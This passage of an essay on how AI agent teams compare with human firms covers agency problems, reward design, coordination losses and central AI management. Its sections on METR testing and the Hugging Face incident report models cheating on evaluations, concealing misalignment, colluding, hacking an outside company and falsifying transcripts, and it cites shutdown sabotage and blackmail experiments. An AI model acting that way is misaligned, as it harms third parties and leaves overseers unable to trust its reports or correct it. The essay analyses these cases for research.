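Suppose that 1,000 copies each face the simulated till once and none of them steals. We can then be 95% confident that the rate of theft in such situations is below about 0.3%. That would be low for one cashier, but in a project that runs 100,000 copies, each facing a similar temptation once a day, there could still be up to 300 thefts a day. A million tests without a theft would lower that limit to about two a week, but only for situations that resemble the tests.

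Selection could go further than testing. Owners could copy emulations cheaply, and the copies would then have different experiences and deal with each other. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010), the paper that Hanson answered, Carl Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls superorganisms. In a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

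A worker ant can give up breeding because the queen, a close relative, breeds instead. In reproductive terms, an AI copy that accepts deletion gives up even less, since its owner can start another from the same file. Owners who need more workers will presumably copy the ones that served them well, so a willingness to accept deletion or do dull work could spread quickly.

Shulman thought well-coordinated superorganisms might help to solve global coordination problems, but might also override human values. Copies can multiply for reasons other than usefulness to people, and selecting for loyalty works only if the selector can recognise it. In an earlier draft of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which AI can make either goods for people or more AI. Some machines in the model tend to multiply too fast. When buyers can't reliably tell these from well-behaved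 machines, the fast multipliers take over, until AI produces only AI and human consumption falls to zero.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The cure for shirking works only if a developer can express what it wants as a reward. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell (2019), whose work Hadfield and Koh draw on, doubt that it can, because employers have never managed to put everything they want into a contract. An employer who wants good service from a call centre can't describe every good call in advance, so the employer pays for something countable, such as the number of customers served. An employee who cared only about pay would hurry every caller off the line. Most employees don't go that far, because they know what the job is for and shared norms fill the gaps in the contract. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train AI agents on similarly narrow, countable goals, and ask how to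 build agents that can fill the gaps as people do.

A harmless case from OpenAI shows how training can encourage behaviour the developer never asked for. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), OpenAI wanted to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality in its models. Nobody can write down what counts as nerdy in every possible conversation, so OpenAI used a reward signal that scored the replies. The signal gave higher scores to replies with metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures than to equivalent replies without them. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so the models wrote more about goblins. Mentioning creatures was an easy way to raise the score, like ending calls early at the call centre, where the aim was good service.

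A bad reward leaves an AI developer worse off than a bad contract leaves an employer, because training changes the worker. A call-centre worker on a bad bonus scheme can stop hurrying callers when the scheme changes, but OpenAI's models carried the habit from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 because it had spread into the wider training data. Training can also alter behaviour that has no obvious connection with the reward. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write security flaws into the code that users requested. The model then also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

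### A conflict between two copies

Even a reward that describes exactly what a developer wants from one AI agent can put several copies of that agent in conflict. Suppose that two copies of a model, A and B, share a machine that is free for ten hours. A has a 10% chance of finishing its task with all ten hours and a 5% chance with five. B has a 90% chance with ten hours and a 50% chance with five. If both copies aim to finish as many of the project's tasks as possible, they give B the whole machine, and the project can expect 0.9 finished tasks.

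Now suppose training rewarded each copy for finishing "my task". A has no reason to give way, because B's success adds nothing to A's score. If they split the time equally, the expected number of finished tasks is 0.55, almost 40% lower than before.

A and B have identical weights and the same goal, worded identically. But "my task" refers to a different task for each, as "my house" does when two neighbours say it. If the developer swapped their assignments, each would do what the other had done. Testing one copy alone would not reveal the problem, because the copy would have nobody to compete with.

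Copies that both want what is best for the project can also disagree if they have seen different things. Suppose A has read an error log suggesting that B's method can't work, so it puts B's chance of success at 5%. A keeps the machine for its own 10% chance, while B, which hasn't seen the log, still expects to succeed. A can end the dispute by sending B the log, because B has no reason to suspect A of lying. If each copy cared only about its own score, B would have to be suspicious, because A would gain by calling B's method broken even if it worked. So Dai's hope that copies can simply ask each other for the truth depends on how the developer wrote the reward.

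A developer could remove A's reason to hold on to the machine by rewarding every copy for the joint result, but this makes training less precise. A copy that contributed nothing receives the same reward as one that did all the work, so training encourages idleness along with effort. This is close to Holmstrom's problem, but it arises when the developer trains the workers rather than when the firm pays them. Another approach is to use contracts, as humans do. Hadfield and Koh report that Haupt and colleagues (2022) got AI systems to cooperate better by letting them write formal contracts with each other.

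### How often do current models cheat?

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR calls it cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task rules out. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

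The model cheated so much that METR couldn't settle on a result:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, but comparing them is still informative about agency problems. An owner who looked only at the scores would credit the model with a time horizon more than twenty times as long as if she had also checked how it earned them, because most of its apparent ability came from cheating.

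METR doesn't report how often the model cheated, only that it detected a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of an earlier METR study, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. That figure is second-hand, and it concerns the longest tasks, on which honest success is hardest. The rate in ordinary work might be quite different, because a colleague who reads a report is harder to fool than an automatic scorer in some ways and easier in others.

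METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, since a developer that notices clumsy cheating would probably notice worse behaviour too. It said it could become more worried about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned a good deal about the test it was in, and OpenAI told METR that the model had also tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. Both observations weaken the case for testing copies before use, because even many clean results prove little about a model that can recognise the tests. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the review did not alter its conclusions.

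### The Hugging Face incident

A month later, a much larger failure provided evidence of how AI agents behave in a group. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of those attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The fullest account of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It analyses about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. The investigators inferred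 what an agent believed or wanted from this written reasoning and from what it did next.

The trouble began with tasks that can't be solved by the permitted method, which the test's designers estimate make up 30% to 40% of the total. AI agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out the expected answers by a forbidden method. They didn't submit these answers because they had concluded, from a paper about the test, that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had used the wrong method.

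No such scorer existed. Wijk and colleagues understand that the AI agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to deceive the imaginary scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer. This behaviour fits neither a loyal worker, who would have reported that the task was impossible, nor a lazy one, who would have given up.

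These AI agents worked hard, as OpenAI had trained them to. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the main model involved was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and that its training also promoted collaboration between AI agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes among its lessons for alignment that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. A worker with the wrong goal can do more damage if it does not shirk.

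The group worked surprisingly well as an organisation. One AI agent with a large budget took over the notes of another with the same task and became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen AI agents had received work that traced back to it. The group developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Some AI agents even agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Shulman predicted this kind of sacrifice from a superorganism.

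The group also had quarrels like A and B's over the machine. One AI agent cancelled its own experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high. Another promised to sacrifice its task, then tried to put off doing so for two hours, and gave in after a third pressed it to keep its word. One gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed shared work that it had asked everyone to leave alone. After a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them. About 95% of the participants were copies of one model, so different weights can't explain much of this behaviour.

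The agents' loyalty to the group did not extend to OpenAI. During the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the 533 AI agents active on the message board joined in, although many wrote that it was outside the scope of their task. In a sample of 100 that joined at the busiest time, an automated analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. In one case this worked, when an agent asked permission to email an outside researcher and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as improper.

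The incident is limited evidence of how ordinary AI workers would behave. The test required hacking, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and only a small minority of the AI agents it had launched took part. The investigators studied transcripts that OpenAI had selected for involvement in the incident, and OpenAI could redact their report. However, the hacking test does not explain everything. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI also found AI agents cheating on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

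Imas and colleagues mention the incident as an example of how alignment can break down in large groups of AI agents. Their earlier phrase about copies seems half right, because the agents came close to executing a common objective, but not the one OpenAI had given them.

### Owners and an AI chief executive

Bostrom's argument requires the parts of an AI system to share the goals of the whole, but the owner of an AI-run project also needs the system to share her goals. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose managers are all copies of one AI chief executive. He says it would have no agency problem between the chief executive and the staff, and that information would flow through it almost without loss. But he expects the agency problem between owners and managers to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about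 the company while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". Patel offers the essay as loose speculation and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

His exception is persuasive because human chief executives are badly informed too. They depend on subordinates, who may object, resign or talk to the board, and a plan against the shareholders usually needs the help of many people who would gain little from it. An AI chief executive could assign every part of such a plan to copies of itself. Owners also often pay human managers partly in shares, so that the managers gain when the owners do, but shares would have no effect on an AI manager whose training had given it no use for money.

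Owners of an AI-run firm would have a new advantage because they could keep a record of everything the managers wrote, including their reasoning. OpenAI had such records in July, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it was not aware of the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. AI agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and in early July their activity caused an outage, which OpenAI investigated before restarting its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. The failure of oversight also delayed OpenAI's work, as it paused some development of new models afterwards.

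Reading the records is expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, to study less than a week of activity. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often sided with the AI agent whose transcript they were reviewing.

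The AI agents that did the reading were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had no evidence that these copies had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. In addition, about 7% of the transcripts contained short passages that the AI agents had falsified as experiments.

An owner who discovers a problem can retrain an AI manager, which shareholders can't do with a human one, but the AI might resist. Hadfield and Koh point to experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's model Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These experiments tested 2025 models in artificial situations, and they don't show how often AI managers would resist in real firms. A manager that knew everything about the company would be in a much better position to resist than the models tested.

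### Which agency costs would remain?

AI workers would probably remove the problems that arise because people dislike effort and pursue their own careers. A project would need no promotions to keep its AI agents motivated, and little supervision to keep them working. If Zenger was right that large research organisations suffer mainly because engineers are hard to choose and motivate, the benefit could be considerable. Free-riding in teams might also shrink. The July incident supports that, but the AI agents involved had been trained to collaborate, and a model trained only to maximise its own score might behave more like A and B.

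AI workers would still game measures, but the pattern would differ. People game bonus schemes in various ways, and some refuse to. If one accountant in twenty is dishonest and a firm picks two independently to sign each payment, both will be dishonest in only one pair in 400. If the firm instead uses two copies of a model that had a one-in-twenty chance of learning dishonesty in training, the chance that both are dishonest is still one in twenty, so the second signature adds almost nothing. Hadfield and Koh make the general point that mistakes shared by copies do not average out. A different model would be a better second signatory, but it is uncertain how much better, since two different OpenAI models took part in the same attack.

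If 5% of people are dishonest, a firm of 1,000 would have about 50 dishonest workers and 950 who could catch them. If the workers are instead 1,000 copies of one AI with a 5% chance of being dishonest, there is a 95% chance that none is dishonest and a 5% chance that all are. The expected number of dishonest workers is 50 in both cases, but an owner can insure against 50 dishonest workers and dismiss them one by one, while her firm may not survive if all 1,000 are dishonest.

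Agency problems grow between the owners and whoever runs the project. They grow most in an AI-run project, where the owners know least compared with the managers. In a human-run project, people can limit these problems by checking more of the work, but that takes up some of the time that loyal AI workers save.

This problem should give rivals only limited comfort. A group of copies that had stopped serving its owner could still grow quickly and keep its secrets, provided its members shared an aim that growth would serve. The July group was cohesive but had no such aim. Its members aimed for passing scores and spent most of their effort on a nonexistent inspector.

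## Do teams of AI agents lose less to coordination than teams of people?

Shah's objection to Dai would still apply even if every copy of a developer's model shared the goal of making the project succeed and none held on to a machine that another could use better. The copies would still have to divide the work, learn what the others had found and combine their results.

### What copies share and what they don't

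Copies start with advantages that no group of people has. They have the same weights, so they know the same facts and use words in the same way. A project can add a hundred workers without recruiting or training anyone, and stop paying for them as soon as the job is done. Copies can exchange files without the distortions that turned Bartlett's owl into a cat. Imas and colleagues imagine thousands of copies exploring different branches of a problem at once and sharing verified results in real time. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that AI agents exploring in parallel can also share a long-term memory, and describes this as an economy of scale with no exact equivalent in human organisations.

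But the weights contain only what the model learned in training. Whatever a copy has learned since it started work is in its context, meaning the instructions, files, messages and notes it can consider at once. The length of this context is limited in current models. Within the limit, a project can give one copy's whole context to a new copy, which carries on where the first stopped, or start ten copies from the same context. It is harder to combine what the ten have learned after they have worked separately for a day, because joining their contexts end to end may exceed the limit, and summaries leave things out.

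Suppose, using invented numbers, that each copy writes 20,000 tokens of notes an hour and can hold a million in its context. A copy that read everyone's notes in full would fill its context in ten hours on a team of five, and in half an hour on a team of a hundred. The team's total reading also grows with roughly the square of its size, as does the number of communication links in Brooks's argument.

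Copies therefore summarise, much as people do. A single AI agent keeps the whole history of a job, but a team has to compress it into messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss a "coordination tax". It cites earlier work in which agents' pictures of the world overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

Copies of one model are also likely to duplicate each other's work. If a hundred workers each pick one of a hundred equally promising ideas at random, they will cover only about 63. Copies will probably do worse, because they tend to find the same ideas promising. They can avoid duplication by keeping a list of who is doing what, but one of them has to maintain the list and all of them have to read it.

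A team of copies also lacks the variety of a human team. Imas and colleagues give the example of a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. Their measure of a firm's competence penalises its weaker skill, so either person alone rates 1.8, while the two together rate 5. Two copies of the coder would still rate 1.8. A project could mix different models to get some of this benefit, but its members would no longer have identical weights.

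Some work can't be divided among workers because each step depends on the result of the one before. If a tenth of a job is like this, a hundred copies can finish the job about nine times as fast as one copy, and adding more copies can never make it more than ten times as fast. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies equally to people, and better communication doesn't raise it.

### When do teams beat a single AI agent?

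Kim and colleagues tested how much these losses matter in practice. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four kinds of work: analysing company finances, searching the web, planning in a game and carrying out office tasks. Each job went to either a single AI agent or a team in one of four arrangements. The members of an independent team never communicated, and the system combined their results at the end. In a centralised team, an AI agent called an orchestrator handed out tasks and reviewed the results. The members of a decentralised team talked directly to each other, and a hybrid team combined these two methods. The researchers compared 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task, keeping the instructions, tools and total tokens the same.

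Centralised teams scored 80.9% higher than a single AI agent on financial analysis. Kim and Liu (2026) explain in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for general readers, that financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. Decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher than a single agent on web searches. In a planning game where each move depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%.

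Independent teams also amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single AI agent, because nobody checked each member's work before it went into the final answer. Adding an orchestrator reduced this to 4.4 times. In Williamson's model of the firm, each layer of management loses part of the message, but here the orchestrator removed more errors than it added.

The heavy losses in planning are partly due to how the token budget was set. Each team got the same number of tokens as a single AI agent, so each member had only a share and used some of it on messages. This is the right comparison for a developer who wants value for money. A developer in a hurry could instead give every member a full budget, and the experiment doesn't show whether a team would still do worse than a single agent if they did.

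Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single AI agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. One reason is that the possible gain shrinks while the overhead of coordinating remains. A team can more than triple a success rate of 30%, but it can raise a rate of 80% by at most a quarter. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a later paper on training AI agents through shared rewards, states more generally that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. Better models could thus make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, but developers will presumably then turn to harder tasks, on which a single agent often fails. The 45% threshold comes from a statistical model that explained only about half of the variation in performance, so it is probably a poor guide to tasks unlike those in the study.

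Older results look worse. Imas and colleagues cite work by Cemri and others (2025) in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of conflicts between members, context lost at handoffs and faulty checking. These results are weaker evidence about teamwork, because the teams used models far less capable than current ones and the failure rates don't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

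### More workers, same deadline

A project with plenty of money may care more about how much it can finish by a deadline than about the cost of each result. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol copies six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access, and measured the share of tests that the new programs passed. They used the five hardest of a benchmark's 200 tasks, including rebuilding FFmpeg, which handles video, and pandoc, which converts documents.

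The teams had no orchestrator. Zhan and colleagues regard an orchestrator as a bottleneck in large groups. Each copy read what the others had done, claimed a piece of work in a shared record, did it, checked it, merged it into the common code and then started again. If two claims overlapped, the copies were supposed to resolve the overlap by messaging each other.

On average, one copy passed 19.31% of the tests, eight copies 20.68%, 32 copies 26.52% and 128 copies 28.78%. On pandoc alone, the pass rate rose from 33.89% with one copy to 50.94% with 128. Increasing the number of copies eightfold, to 1,024, added about four percentage points, bringing the rate to 55.06%. All these gains came on tasks where one copy scored below 45%, so they are consistent with the threshold in the earlier study.

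Pass rates may understate how much the extra copies contributed, since the remaining tests are probably harder than the ones a single copy can pass. The time teams took to reach the same result is easier to interpret. On pandoc, eight copies had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 copies by the 60-minute check and 128 copies by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many copies were about three times as fast, although checks so far apart give only a rough figure. The 128 copies used 64 hours of working time in total, about five times the 12 hours used by the eight copies.

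The copies also developed procedures familiar from offices. In one team of 32, several reviewers approved a change, then withdrew their approval when another copy found a case where the change failed. Teams of 128 chose reviewers by their past experience and agreed on a standard way to merge new code. In a team of 1,024, several copies specialised in combining the others' work. A copy that needed a specialist would ask several, accept the first to reply and cancel its other requests. Nobody had told them to do this, and they had no obvious private interests to protect. Some of what people call bureaucracy may be what a large group needs to work on one thing.

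Zhan and colleagues gave the single copy the same six hours as the team, so their main results don't show how it would have done with more time. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5 come closer to showing the effect of extra time. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, a team of a hundred was far ahead of teams of ten and thirty, but the smaller teams caught up when given longer.

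A formula for AI agents that do research describes a similar trade-off between workers and time. *AIRA_2* (2026) models a team's performance $P$, on a scale from 0 to 100, as

$$P = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = a\,\log(bt+1)\,\log(cN+1)$$

where $N$ is the number of AI agents, $t$ is the time they have, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Once the team is fairly large, doubling it adds about the same amount to $g$ each time, and extra workers help less when the team already has plenty of time. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before they fitted it, however, so the fit is weak evidence that the returns really diminish in this way.

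### What are a hundred copies worth?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, tried to summarise such losses in a single number in his essay *Swarm scaling* (2026). He borrowed what economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, which plays the same role as the scaling exponent $\gamma$ in Williamson's model: $N$ copies together do $N^{\gamma}$ times the work of one. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimated the exponent for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol at between 0.5 and 0.7. For a hundred copies, this gives

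$$100^{0.5} = 10, \qquad 100^{0.7} \approx 25$$

So a hundred copies would do the work of 10 to 25 copies working without any loss. With the losses assumed in the earlier example of Williamson's model, a hundred workers would do the work of 81. That example left out duplicated work and steps that have to happen in order, so it probably overstates how much human firms get done.

Ord thinks his range is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. If he is right, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol lose about as much to coordination as people do, despite sharing the same weights. But the economists' parameter comes from models of research across a whole economy, where rival laboratories duplicate each other's work partly because they keep it secret. A single project with shared files should be able to avoid some of that duplication.

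Max Ringelmann, a French engineer, provided another human comparison by measuring how hard people pulled on a rope. Eight people together pulled only about as hard as four pulling at full strength would have. This corresponds to total output growing as the number of workers raised to the power of about two thirds, but some of the loss came from people making less effort, which AI workers need not do. Imas and colleagues cite Ord and a 2026 paper on AI teams by Bertalanič and Fortuna, named after the Ringelmann effect, for the finding that adding AI agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

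Nobody seems to have given the same jobs to human and AI teams of several sizes, which is what a proper comparison would require. The data on AI teams alone are also thin. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests, one of finding difficult information on the web and one of exploiting known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported results for only 1, 4 and 16 AI agents. The paper fits them with

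$$p(N) = 1 - [1-p(1)]\,N^{-\beta}$$

where $p(N)$ is the success rate of $N$ AI agents and $\beta$ measures how much they gain from working together. If $\beta$ were 0.25, sixteen AI agents would fail half as often as one. Many different curves can pass close to three points, and the paper acknowledges that the results don't establish a scaling law.

A low exponent may come from the job itself rather than from poor teamwork. By Amdahl's law, a hundred copies with perfect teamwork would work only 10 to 25 times as fast as one if between 9% and 3% of the job had to be done one step at a time. That is the same range as Ord's. If such steps are the main reason for the loss, training AI agents to communicate better would help little, and developers would gain more by dividing the work differently.

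Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the size of the exponent. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A model by Chan and colleagues (2026) assumes that doubling effective research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. With Ord's exponents, doubling the number of copies would multiply output by only 1.4 to 1.6. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because "effective" labour may already allow for some losses from working together. But a forecaster who treats each copy as a full extra researcher will probably overestimate what the copies achieve.

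### Speed or ability?

The calculation with a hundred copies leaves out the value of finishing sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of moving fluids. Naam reports that around 10,000 of them worked at the same time during an 88-hour run, which adds up to about a hundred years of working time. If Ord's exponents held for a team this large, the group did as much as 100 to 630 copies working without coordination losses, and one copy would have needed roughly one to six years to do the same work. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival might accept wasting most of its computing time to get an answer in four days.

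The large group may not have been necessary. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told Dwarkesh Patel that a thousand AI agents might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the expense. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as quoted in Understanding AI. *Avalon-M1* adds that OpenAI didn't try a single AI agent on the problem. People also did some of the organising. They chose which version of the problem each group received, moved AI agents between problems and passed insights between groups.

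In July 2026, AI agents succeeded at a more ordinary job, porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. One engineer supervised about 50 workflows of agents, which ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting suits a team because the old program shows what each part of the new one should do, so the members have less to discuss than if they were designing something new. Like the Navier–Stokes proof, the port shows that a large AI team can finish a demanding job, but it doesn't show how much of the team's effort was wasted.

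Naam believes that extra AI agents mainly speed up work and do much less to make hard problems solvable. Anthropic's results for teams of ten to a hundred support him. But Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher than single AI agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. One task was finished only by a team. The teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress.

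Limited context could explain such results. On a long task, a single AI agent has to condense its earlier work to make room for more, and may lose something it needs later. A team can divide the material so that no member has to hold all of it. If so, a model with a longer context might manage alone what only a team can do now, but this is hard to tell from a few benchmarks.

In AI research, working faster can lead to more capable AI. A team that runs more experiments in a month may help build a better model sooner, even though the team itself doesn't become more intelligent. It still has to wait for each experiment to finish. Brown doesn't expect AI research to become a hundred times faster soon, though he hasn't ruled out three times faster.

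### Can AI agents learn to work together?

Part of the loss comes from how developers trained their models. Brown explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, so messages from others disrupted their reasoning and they seemed to tend to work by themselves. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other AI agents, with a shared goal and tools for sending messages. Brown called this collaborative behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Imas and colleagues report that the training easily gets stuck with the agents working independently. One likely reason is that none of the agents can write helpful messages at first, so each scores better by ignoring the others and none gets any practice in communicating.

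Experiments suggest that training can overcome some coordination losses. *s³* (2026) trained teams of four agents to cooperate and then tested them in larger groups. In one task, which required collecting information from every member, groups of eight succeeded more than twenty times as often as control groups trained differently. The advantage lasted up to twelve members, but every method struggled at sixteen. In a second task, agents searched for a solution and could succeed without talking to each other. There, four agents trained to cooperate did nearly as well as six trained alone. At the largest sizes, groups that never communicated also succeeded almost every time, so cooperation mainly reduced the number of agents needed.

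*Waggle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bigger groups. When a team doubled from 64 to 128 AI agents, its success on one benchmark fell from 15.4% to 8.6% under a fixed coordination rule, and from 68.5% to 56.8% under a rule the system had learned. The learned rule made the 128-agent team more than six times as successful, but doubling the team still reduced its success by about a sixth.

Better organisation can help a team of AI agents even if the model stays the same. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, had planner agents divide up the job of rebuilding the database program SQLite and worker agents carry out the pieces. Under Cursor's old system, the team saved 68,000 changes, had more than 70,000 clashes between edits and wrote 64,305 lines of code. Two agents sometimes built the same thing independently. Under a new system with the same model, the team saved about 1,000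 changes, had fewer than 1,000 clashes and produced a working program of 9,908 lines. Cursor has a commercial interest in presenting its new system well, but if its account is roughly accurate, most of the old team's activity was waste that could be removed without changing the model.

Adding a manager doesn't always help. In the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which AI agents ran a small shop, Anthropic put an AI chief executive in charge of an AI shopkeeper that gave too many discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the shop gave out more refunds and store credit, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A manager is badly placed to correct weaknesses it shares with its subordinate. Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than adding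 the chief executive did.

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick says he used to expect that people would have to design teams of AI agents as carefully as they build a company. He now thinks organising work is another skill that AI can learn. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face and those that rebuilt pandoc organised themselves without anyone giving them a plan. But even a well-organised team can gain little from adding another thousand agents.

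Better training therefore seems likely to reduce some of these losses more than others. Clashing edits, ignored messages and duplicated work have already fallen sharply in some systems, and Ord's exponents could rise as developers improve these systems further. But some steps will still depend on earlier ones, and what a large group has learned will still have to be condensed into something one member can use. Longer contexts would let each member take in more, though a growing team would eventually outgrow them.

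Even if the exponents never rise, an AI project would have an advantage that they don't measure. Whenever a result is worth the computing time, it can add 10,000 trained agents for less than a week and then return to the small teams that waste least, while a human research organisation can't hire and dismiss that many trained people so quickly.

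## Could one central AI know enough to run a very large organisation?

A project that adds 10,000 AI agents for a few days has to assign them work and use what they find. Managers in a human firm rely on what their subordinates tell them to do this. An AI-run firm could put a copy of the same manager in every office and pool what the copies learn. Economists argued for decades about whether any single decision-maker could know that much, and AI has reopened the argument.

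### One manager in every office

Dwarkesh Patel uses Google as the example in his speculative essay on automated firms, which he developed with the AI economics researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he works from filtered reports and a few important meetings. Patel imagines an "AI Sundar" whose copies replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to its software and answer every customer. A larger central system, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running it, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

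Copying a model is already easy, and Patel points out that a firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. But a copy has only the skills of the original, so a firm can't copy an engineer with twenty years' experience of its systems until some model has acquired that experience.

Merging would combine what the copies learn separately. Patel compares it to Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. Mega-Sundar might learn from written summaries, from its copies' internal representations or through direct changes to its weights. Written summaries are easy to produce today, but learning through the weights is much harder while a model is in use. Letta, a company that sells software for AI agents with memory, says developers freeze language models' weights at release. It names one notable exception, a Cursor code-completion model that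 keeps learning from users' reactions. That model learns centrally from many people's work, as mega-Sundar would, but only about short pieces of code.

One difficulty is that training a model on new material can damage skills it already had. Researchers are looking for ways round this. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes a method that extracts lessons from records of a model's use and trains them into its weights, without human grading. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) propose a service that would update AI agents from their accumulated experience.

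Forecasts differ on when this will work well. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought learning on the job as well as people do might take another five to ten years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the size of the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

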